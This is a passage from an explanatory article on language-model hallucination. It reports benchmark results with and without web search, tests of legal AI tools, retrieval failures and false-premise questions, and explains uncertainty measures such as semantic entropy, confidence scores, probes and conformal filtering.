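To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations and sampled five claims per answer, giving up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. Because programmers seldom cite sources, a coding answer failed if it contained any invented package, import or function. For this subject, they used all 200 conversations. The published averages therefore combine per-claim rates for three subjects with a per-answer rate for code.

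### Results with and without web search

Two models ran both with and without search. The figures are hallucination rates.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
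| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average and cut GPT's by more than a quarter. Without search, GPT-5.2's average was 26 points lower than that of the small GPT-5-nano, a slightly smaller difference than search made for Claude.

Nearly all of Claude's improvement came in research and medicine, where it had been wrong more than 80% of the time without search. Those error rates were so high partly because the task required a source for every claim, which a model without search has to cite from memory. Few people would ask for that in ordinary use. Some of the measured improvement is therefore in the ability to cite, and we should expect search to prevent fewer errors where nobody asks for citations.

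Search did not help in two cases. GPT's rate on law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Neither rise is convincing evidence of harm, because with about 1,500 claims or 600 answers in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. Changing how long GPT-5.2 reasoned affected its rate on law more than search did. The rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

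Fan and colleagues don't explain these two results. Programming alone can't account for Claude's increase, because GPT's rate there halved, with large falls in all four languages tested. Most of Claude's increase came from one language, Elixir, where failures rose from 23.3% to 32.0% of 150 answers. For law, the most likely explanation is that many of the questions resemble bar exam questions and require applying a familiar rule. One asks whether a witness may repeat what a defendant said about his travel plans the night before an alleged crime. A search can find the rule, but retrieving it would add little if it appeared many times in the model's training data. This explanation is incomplete, because Claude improved by nearly 12 points on the same subject.

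### Real sources, unsupported claims

The benefit of search is clearest on the research questions. With search, the share of Claude's claims that cited a source that didn't exist or had wrong details fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims that their cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

These two kinds of failure overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the faulty references from all hallucinations leaves the claims whose cited source is real but doesn't establish them. The last two columns of the table add up to the first.

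| Research questions | All hallucinations | Source wrong or non-existent | Source real, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |

The last column hardly changes for GPT. Search replaced most of its faulty references with real ones, but nearly half of all its claims still cited a real paper that didn't support them. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from about 66% without search to 49% with it, so GPT did get somewhat better at describing its sources. Claude improved far more on this measure, from 74% to 24%.

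One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model might therefore see only a title and a short extract, which is enough to cite a paper correctly but not to describe its method or results in detail. Claude also cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore be partly due to choosing sources that are easier to read and summarize. A reader who needs the original research may prefer GPT's sources but have to check them more carefully.

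Fan and colleagues suggest that models get titles right more often than contents because titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. If so, many of the unsupported claims arise when a model has learned that a paper exists and roughly what it is about, and adds the kind of finding that such papers tend to report. A search that returns only the title and abstract doesn't supply the missing details. The test can't show how many of the claims arose this way, because it records only whether a source supports a claim, not why the model made it.

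A smaller experiment by the same researchers supports the idea that models are more likely to make things up when they have partial knowledge than when they have none. They asked several models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models made up details more often about the obscure items and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. This may be because the training text contains just enough about an obscure work for a model to guess. A search can add the most for obscure facts of this kind.

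Mistakes also persist through a conversation. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and models repeated between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from their first answer. A false citation becomes part of the prompt for later turns, and the model may treat it much as it would a retrieved document. In programming, hallucination rates fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

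### How far to trust the rates

The judge is a language model, GPT-5-mini. Fan and colleagues compared it with two postgraduate students who spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with the students on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of contents, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of contents. The judge is accurate enough to establish a fall from 84% to 30%, but a difference of a few points between two models could be due to its errors. The comparison covered ten answers on research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

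The standard is also strict, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of what Claude wrote was false. A claim fails if its source supports only part of it, even if the whole claim is true, and a legal citation fails if the page number is wrong. The rate also doesn't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers sought out subjects with many obscure details. The models date from late 2025.

The contrast with SimpleQA is still large, and longer answers don't explain it. They have more chances to contain an error, but outside programming HalluHard counts individual claims. The two benchmarks differ in how the model has to use documents. One sentence on one page is enough to answer a SimpleQA question, while a HalluHard question requires the model to choose several sources, read them closely and avoid adding anything that they don't contain.

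### Legal research tools

Some companies that sell legal databases advertised their AI tools as avoiding or even eliminating hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims on Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4, which had no legal database to search.

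The researchers registered their plan in advance and asked each system more than 200 questions. Some were ordinary research questions. Others concerned a particular jurisdiction, a recent change in the law, or a simple fact about a case, and a few contained a false assumption. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it.

| System | Answers with a hallucination |
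|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | about 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 33% |
| GPT-4 | about 43% |

All three tools did better than GPT-4, but even the best of them hallucinated on about one question in six. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had equal hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60%. More than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's full answers contained a hallucination. A low overall hallucination rate can therefore come from accurate answers or from few answers, so a buyer needs to know the accuracy rate as well as the hallucination rate.

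Retrieving from a trustworthy collection is not enough to prevent false statements. Asked about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a genuine opinion in the database, and it is a bad source for this question only because a later decision replaced it. A search for similar wording may not detect that. Legal writing had also treated the test as the law for thirty years, so the training prior probably favoured the same answer. When the retrieved text and the prior support the same mistake, the prompt contains nothing to correct it.

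The tests took place in 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to these companies' current products. HalluHard partly updates them, since Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from this study. Even with web search, about a third of the legal claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking failed. That figure is a share of claims, not whole answers, and HalluHard judges citations more strictly, so the results don't show whether general-purpose assistants now do better than the specialist tools did in 2024.

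### Documents that do not settle the question

In the worked example, bad or missing documents produced most of the errors. A bad document is often on the right subject and contains nothing false, but lacks the fact needed to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. A biography that describes a chemist's career but doesn't give her birthplace is insufficient for a question about where she was born, even if a search engine ranks it as highly relevant.

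Researchers can separate the two parts of the error rate by comparing a model's answers when the documents are sufficient with its answers when they aren't. Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with sufficient documents, but with insufficient ones they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They still answered some of these questions correctly by combining the documents with what they had learned in training, so a rule against answering from insufficient documents would also prevent some correct answers.

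Retrieving documents that lack the information needed to answer a question can be worse than retrieving none. Google's small model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no documents and to 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. It usually declined to answer without documents, and the insufficient ones seem to have made it more likely to answer. If the gap in error rates is this large, a search that returns something for every question may do more harm than one that sometimes returns nothing.

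Newer models vary widely in how well they resist inventing evidence that a document lacks. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) uses long prompts and 204 questions about a metric that the target document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it worked as an agent, so its score is hard to compare. The open-weight models in Roig's study differed just as widely. The best scores suggest that models can largely avoid this kind of error. However, the missing item in such a test is clearly defined, and a model may find it harder to notice when a document covers most of a question but not all of it.

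### Questions with a false premise

A question can also lack an answer because it assumes something untrue. One question in the legal study asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States, when she had in fact joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. Searching makes this kind of error easy because it looks for pages that match the question, and pages about Ginsburg and the case match it closely.

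*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a system with many more safeguards, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model first answers from memory. If it rates its own claims as reliable, the software releases that answer without a search. Otherwise the software searches trusted sites on the subject and then, if necessary, the open web. It discards irrelevant documents, has the model write a new answer, and checks each claim in that answer against the documents. If neither search produces a supported answer, the software returns an apology instead.

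Another model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the results with what Llama 3.1 wrote unaided.

| Question set | Questions | System preferred | Tie | Unaided answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA (who held a post when) | 86 | 72 | 10 | 4 |
| MMLU Global Facts (statistics) | 50 | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| FreshQA (recent events) | 150 | 97 | 37 | 16 |
| TruthfulQA (popular myths) | 150 | 82 | 56 | 12 |
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 150 | 75 | 45 | 30 |

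The system did best on precise dates and figures, which a small model is unlikely to have memorized, and worst on general knowledge, where the unaided model could often answer correctly. TimeQA originally had 150 questions, but the researchers lost 64 when they used up their search quota. The table shows preferences rather than error rates. In about a dozen of the losses, for example, the system correctly denied that something had happened but took several paragraphs to do so, and the judge preferred a plain "No".

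Of the 65 cases in which the judge preferred the unaided answer, Haque and colleagues attribute about 14 to false or unanswerable premises. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the system found reports of Argentina's 2022 victory, which was his first, and wrongly confirmed that he had won a second. On TimeQA, it sometimes had no record of who held a post in the years in question and inferred an answer from jobs the person had held around that time. In both cases the search had found true and relevant text, but the model gave an answer that the text didn't support.

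Refusing more often is not a complete solution. On FreshQA, the system answered 116 of the 150 questions with a denial, and Haque and colleagues count all 116 as correct. Yet they also report that 39% of the questions, or about 58, had a false or unresolved premise. Unless many of the other questions also called for the answer "no", the system must have refused many that it could have answered.

Haque and colleagues propose a separate check, before any search, of whether the question has an answer. This would probably catch the Messi error, provided that the model has learned how many World Cups he has won. It would help less with recent events or obscure people, because before the search the model can use only its training. For those questions, the check would work better after the search, when the model can compare the premise with the retrieved documents.

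## Ways of measuring a model's uncertainty

Retrieval leaves some false answers in place, and they read just like the true ones. Uncertainty measurement gives each answer a score meant to distinguish false answers from true ones, usually without looking anything up. The score may come from the model's token probabilities, its answers to the same question asked several times, its stated confidence, or the numbers it computes internally.

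### Facts, wording and correctness

A model can be uncertain how to phrase an answer but certain of the fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A measure that counted these as three different answers would report high uncertainty when only the wording varies.

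A confidence score measures how strongly a model favours an answer, which can still be false. The score helps to catch false answers only if they tend to get lower scores than true ones. Researchers judge these scores by their calibration and by how well they rank true answers above false ones, and a score can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. To measure how far a model is from a perfect match, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

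calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 35 of them right, then gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The first bin has a gap of 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy and the second has none, so the calibration error, the average of the two gaps, is 10 points.

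A model can have a low calibration error and still give many false answers. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and cites a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must assign some probability to false facts.

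AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three right ones have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

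The model that always reports 50% has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every answer the same score. A model that reports 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong has an AUROC of 1, but the 98% would badly mislead anyone who took it literally.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest measures use probabilities that the model has already computed while writing its answer. Software can look at the probability of each token in the answer, or at the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability spreads:

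H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible tokens, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the Bank of Canada's plans for interest rates, in which the next word is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.90 nats. If "raise" had probability 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy would be 0.39 nats.

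*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why a model's uncertainty might reveal false statements. A model that has read about Lionel Messi will give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". But many occupations are about equally likely after "John Smith is a", so whichever one the model picks is probably wrong.

These measures need only one answer, but the service that runs the model has to reveal the model's token probabilities. Some commercial services reveal them for the 10 to 20 most likely tokens at each step. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) found in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that this is usually enough. For a Mistral model, the top ten tokens typically accounted for all but 0.01% of the probability. Their basic score is the average entropy over all the tokens in an answer.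 A second version, trained on labelled answers, also uses the highest entropy values, because high uncertainty about one name or number can matter more than low uncertainty in the rest of the sentence. Services usually report probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the developer has chosen, so a low temperature does not hide uncertainty from these measures.

Token measures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, and they can also understate uncertainty about facts. In the earlier example of the Californian cities, the first token "San" had a probability of 60%, but the answer "San Diego" had only 31%.

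### Agreement among repeated answers

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT to work with services that return only text. They reasoned that a model will keep repeating facts it has learned, but that what it invents will differ between attempts. The method generates 20 more answers at a temperature of 1. In one version, a language model then checks whether each of these samples supports each sentence of the original answer. If 15 samples don't support a sentence, it gets a score of 0.75. Testing a ten-sentence answer therefore takes 20 extra answers and 200 checks.

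Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to meanings instead of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. They ask the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1. They also take one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which is the answer they want to judge.
2. A language model compares the ten answers. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as one.
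3. They estimate the probability of each meaning by adding up the probabilities of the answers that express it. If the service hides those probabilities, they use the share of the ten answers instead, which works about as well.
4. They put these probabilities into the entropy formula.

Suppose the question is where the obscure Portuguese engineer was born, and the ten answers name four cities.

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
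|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Porto | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Coimbra | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Braga | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.28 |

The semantic entropy is 1.28 nats. Ten different cities would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. If the model answers the car wash question with "walk" all ten times, or with "drive" all ten times, there is a single meaning with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

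The result depends on how the comparison in step 2 treats differences in detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The software counted these as two meanings, which raised the measured uncertainty even though the answer was right. Long answers need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may cover different events. The researchers therefore split a biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers to those questions.

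Methods based on agreement often take 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer, according to Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Decoding Memories*. Their method reuses computations when several answers begin with the same words, which makes generation up to three times as fast. Comparing the answers takes further computation, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers take 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

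### Confidence in words or numbers

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. A developer adds an instruction such as "give the probability that your answer is correct", and the model writes a number after its answer. This works with any service and uses a few extra tokens. In a related method, P(True), the developer shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

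A model's stated confidence is also generated text, so it has a training prior too. People may write "90% confident" more often than "35% confident", whatever the question. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that stated confidence scores partly imitate the language of the training text instead of reflecting uncertainty about the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the tested models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same questions.

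Larger models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some could be worked out, while others required facts that a model is unlikely to have, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The models were graded by Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Even a model that is right 80% of the time would do worse if it always claimed 99% confidence, with a score of 0.196.

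Stated confidence can also fail when the evidence is available but hard to find. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had leading models from six companies search folders of invented financial documents. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points when the folders also held irrelevant documents. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

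### Classifiers trained on activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes in its layers as it processes text. Researchers can collect them for thousands of answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, often called a probe, to predict whether an answer is right. The probe needs activations from only one answer at a time, so it adds almost no computation. However, this method requires labeled training answers and access to the model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

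A probe that learns to detect errors on one kind of question may fail on another. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple probe did worse on a different set of questions from the one it was trained on, and Gao and colleagues describe this as a general weakness.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the classifier to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so it doesn't need answers labeled as correct or incorrect. The classifier can then estimate semantic entropy from one answer instead of ten. But it predicts only how much the model's answers would differ in meaning, so even a perfect probe would show no uncertainty when the model would repeat the same false answer every time.

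### Removing claims until a target is met

A score can rank answers without showing how doubtful an answer must be before software should remove it. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set that threshold, so that a chosen share of answers will contain nothing false. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply the idea to answers that contain several claims:

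1. A model splits each answer into claims and scores them, for instance by counting how many of five further samples contain the same claim.
2. People check the claims in a set of example answers.
3. For each example, the software finds the lowest threshold that is safe, meaning that no false claim scores as high as that.
4. The software picks a threshold that is high enough for the chosen share of the examples.
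5. It removes every claim below that threshold from new answers and joins the rest into a readable text.

With 49 examples and a target of 80%, the software picks the 40th lowest of the 49 safe thresholds. A new answer's safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions relative to those 49, so the chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold is 40 in 50, or 80%.

That last step assumes exchangeability, meaning the examples and the new question come from the same source, so shuffling them would make no difference. The assumption fails easily. When *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from smaller models, accuracy could fall below the target. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that developers can also break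 the assumption by changing how they run the model after setting the threshold, even if the questions stay the same.

Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from less than a third to about 80% by removing roughly half the claims. In one case, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Removing individual claims suits biographies better than reasoning, where one step may depend on another. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining steps must also form a coherent argument.

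The guarantee is an average over all questions. If 10% of questions concern a popular myth, the filter can fail on every one of them and still reach 80% overall by succeeding on 89% of the rest. The guarantee doesn't improve the scores either. A false claim that appears in all five samples has the highest possible score, so a threshold that removes it will remove everything else too. If more than about 20% of the examples contain such a claim, the software can meet an 80% target only by returning empty answers. (Mohri and Hashimoto soften this by using GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.)

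### Why prior-driven errors can look certain

Semantic entropy is zero for ten repetitions of "walk" and for ten repetitions of "drive". This leads to the main objection to using uncertainty against prior-driven errors:

1. The methods detect spread, which occurs when a model divides its probability among several answers.
2. A dominant training prior removes spread by giving one answer nearly all the probability.
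3. The errors that owe most to the prior therefore look certain, and the methods miss them.

The first premise is true for token entropy, agreement among samples, and probes that predict semantic entropy. It is not true by definition for stated confidence or for classifiers trained on right and wrong answers. Those methods may still miss the same errors, but only experiments can show whether they do.

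Whether the second premise holds depends on how strong the prior is and how much the evidence counts. In the earlier example, prior odds of 99 to 1 gave the familiar answer a probability of 99%, so ten samples would all agree about 90% of the time. Contrary evidence of 20 to 1 reduced the probability to 83%, and all ten would then agree only about 16% of the time. Evidence too weak to change the answer can therefore still produce some visible uncertainty. This uncertainty is hard to interpret because, with two possible answers, a probability of 83% gives an entropy of 0.46 nats whether the favoured answer is true or false.

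Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change when only the random sampling changes. They say it is not suited to consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data.

Pesaranghader and Li write that entropy measures "fail completely" on confident, repeated errors, and recommend calibration error for these cases. Calibration error can show that a model is overconfident, but it describes a set of answers that someone has already checked. If a model is right on only 75% of the answers in which it has 95% confidence, the calibration error doesn't show which 25% are wrong.

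A method can have a good overall AUROC and still fail to detect errors that a model repeats, because AUROC is an average over the wrong answers. Suppose 80% of a model's errors vary across samples and the method has an AUROC of 0.9 on those, while the other 20% repeat and the method does no better than chance (0.5) on them. The overall AUROC is still 0.82.

### Do the errors scatter or repeat?

When a model fills a gap in its knowledge with a guess, the guess often changes each time the question is asked. Farquhar and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA 2 for the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. One answer said it inhibited a signalling pathway, another that it organized the cell's internal skeleton, and a third that it controlled the exchange of genes between chromosomes. A fourth mentioned lipid metabolism, which is close to the correct function. The model had little information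 about the protein, and several functions sounded typical of one. Semantic entropy correctly flagged the answer.

But the answers can also agree when the model lacks the relevant information, if one answer is common enough in similar cases. If nearly every Portuguese engineer in the training text came from Lisbon, the model would output "Lisbon" ten times even if it had no information about this particular engineer.

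A model can also seem certain about something it doesn't know once it has started making claims about it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined unsupported claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a series, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims. In the earlier example, once the biography has called the lawyer a doctor, the model may have little doubt that this person went to medical school.

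Models repeat the same answer more often when the prior overrides evidence, but far from always. The 33 models that answered "walk" all ten times had a semantic entropy of zero. A model tested near the distance where it switches to "drive" would give both answers and appear uncertain.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on facts a model knew. They selected questions the model answered correctly every time, then asked them again after opening text that should not have changed the answers, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model now got some of them wrong. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most likely token and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10% to 40% of the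 errors fell on the certain side. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%. Most of these errors therefore fell on the uncertain side, even though the model knew the answers.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. About 20% of such errors by the base version of Mistral had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those by the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9.

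Repeated errors may also make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models, scattered errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes agreement more likely than at 1. They also did not establish what causes self-consistent errors, so some may not come from a strong prior.

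### Looking for doubt elsewhere

One reply to the objection is that a model's activations may contain signs of an error that its answers don't show. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the part that determines stated confidence. A model could therefore write "95%" while its activations indicated that the answer was probably wrong. Tan and colleagues found that classifiers still worked on self-consistent errors, though less well than on scattered ones. This reply is probably strongest for overridden evidence, where the model has the right information and something in its activations may reflect the conflict. If a model has learned a myth as a fact, its activations may look the same as they do for a true belief.

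Another approach is to reword the question. Ten samples of one prompt test only the effect of random sampling, whereas rewording the prompt can change the model's most likely answer. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts a company's profit for the second quarter of 2024 at $3.7 billion, then at $4.1 billion when the question is reworded. Bhatt applies a similar test to answers based on documents, using software that rewrites each claim in several ways and checks whether the document seems to support every version equally. A claim gets a worse score if the result changes with the wording.

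Simhi and colleagues' results give this approach some support. They asked the same questions after a second opening, a conversation between two students. Of the trivia questions that led Llama to make a confident error after at least one opening, 27% did so after both. Chance would have produced about 4%, so these errors are not random noise. But the other 73% led to a confident error after only one opening, so comparing the answers given after each opening might have exposed those errors.

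Software can also put the same question to a different model. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, and found that Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6% of them. Chakrabarti used a stronger model during generation to steer a weaker one away from words to which the two models assigned unusually different probabilities. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, but the stronger model had to run alongside the weaker one at every step.

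Checking a model's answer against a second model's helps less when both have learned the same tendency from similar text. In the car-wash test, if one model answered "walk" every time, a second model picked at random from the other 52 would have had a 62% chance of doing the same.

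## How well uncertainty measures catch false answers

Measures of spread should catch errors that vary between attempts but miss those the model repeats, as it may when a strong prior causes the error. Farquhar and colleagues' original tests of semantic entropy, from 2024, give only an average over both kinds. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, meaning that a wrong answer scored higher than a right one about four times in five. An entropy measure that ignored meaning had an AUROC of 0.69. The tests used early models, such as LLaMA 2.

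### Scattered and repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately on newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They used general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ, and judged the answer each model gave at T = 0. They used two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, which were all repeated (self-consistent) errors in one set and all scattered errors in the other. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged here over the four models and two question sets.

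| Method | Scattered errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting scattered errors, but it was the worst of all methods at detecting repeated ones. Its poor result on repeated errors follows almost from their definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. Its score on these errors is slightly below 0.5, presumably because right answers sometimes vary between samples and so look more doubtful than the repeated errors.

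The other rows are more informative, because those methods don't count agreement. Token probability was only a little better than chance on repeated errors, and P(True) also became much less useful. Probes performed best. Even a probe trained on a different set of questions gave a repeated error a higher score than a correct answer three times in four, so the activations contain some sign of an error that the model's answers don't show.

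Adding a second model improved detection further. The researchers gave it the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on its activations, and combined the two scores. The second model didn't have to be stronger than the first. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B to science questions, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.83 to 0.85, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88. Like any probe of the first model, though, this method needs that model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

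Semantic entropy's overall AUROC depends on what share of the errors are repeated. With the averages in the table, it would be about 0.80 if one error in five were repeated and 0.67 if half were. Larger models make fewer scattered errors but about as many repeated ones, so an average measured on an older or smaller model is likely to overstate how well the method works on a newer or larger one.

### Certain errors on facts the model knows

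A repeated error may come from a strong prior or from a false belief that the model learned in training. Like Simhi and colleagues' earlier study, *HACK* separates the two by taking questions that the model answers correctly every time and asking them again after different opening text.

Between 4% and 14% of the known answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the opening. Openings that asked for accuracy didn't prevent this. After an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

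To confirm that the knowledge was there, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations on right and wrong answers, and added it to the activations while the model was answering. This steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of errors on facts the model had never got right. This gap supports the classification, although steering left most errors of both kinds in place.

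As reported earlier, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, but these make up a much smaller share of all errors. Llama 3.1 8B never gave the right answer to 7,356 of the TriviaQA questions. It knew the answers to 15,829 others but got about 5% of them wrong after a natural-sounding opening, which makes roughly 825 errors. Errors on known facts were therefore about a tenth of the total, and high-certainty errors on known facts were at most about 4%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the same calculation gives 5% and 2%.

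This estimate covers only one way a model can be certain and wrong. It leaves out false beliefs, which neither study counted, and questions like those in TrapQA, where a model has to recognize that a fact is relevant. The total rate of errors made with certainty could be much higher than 4%.

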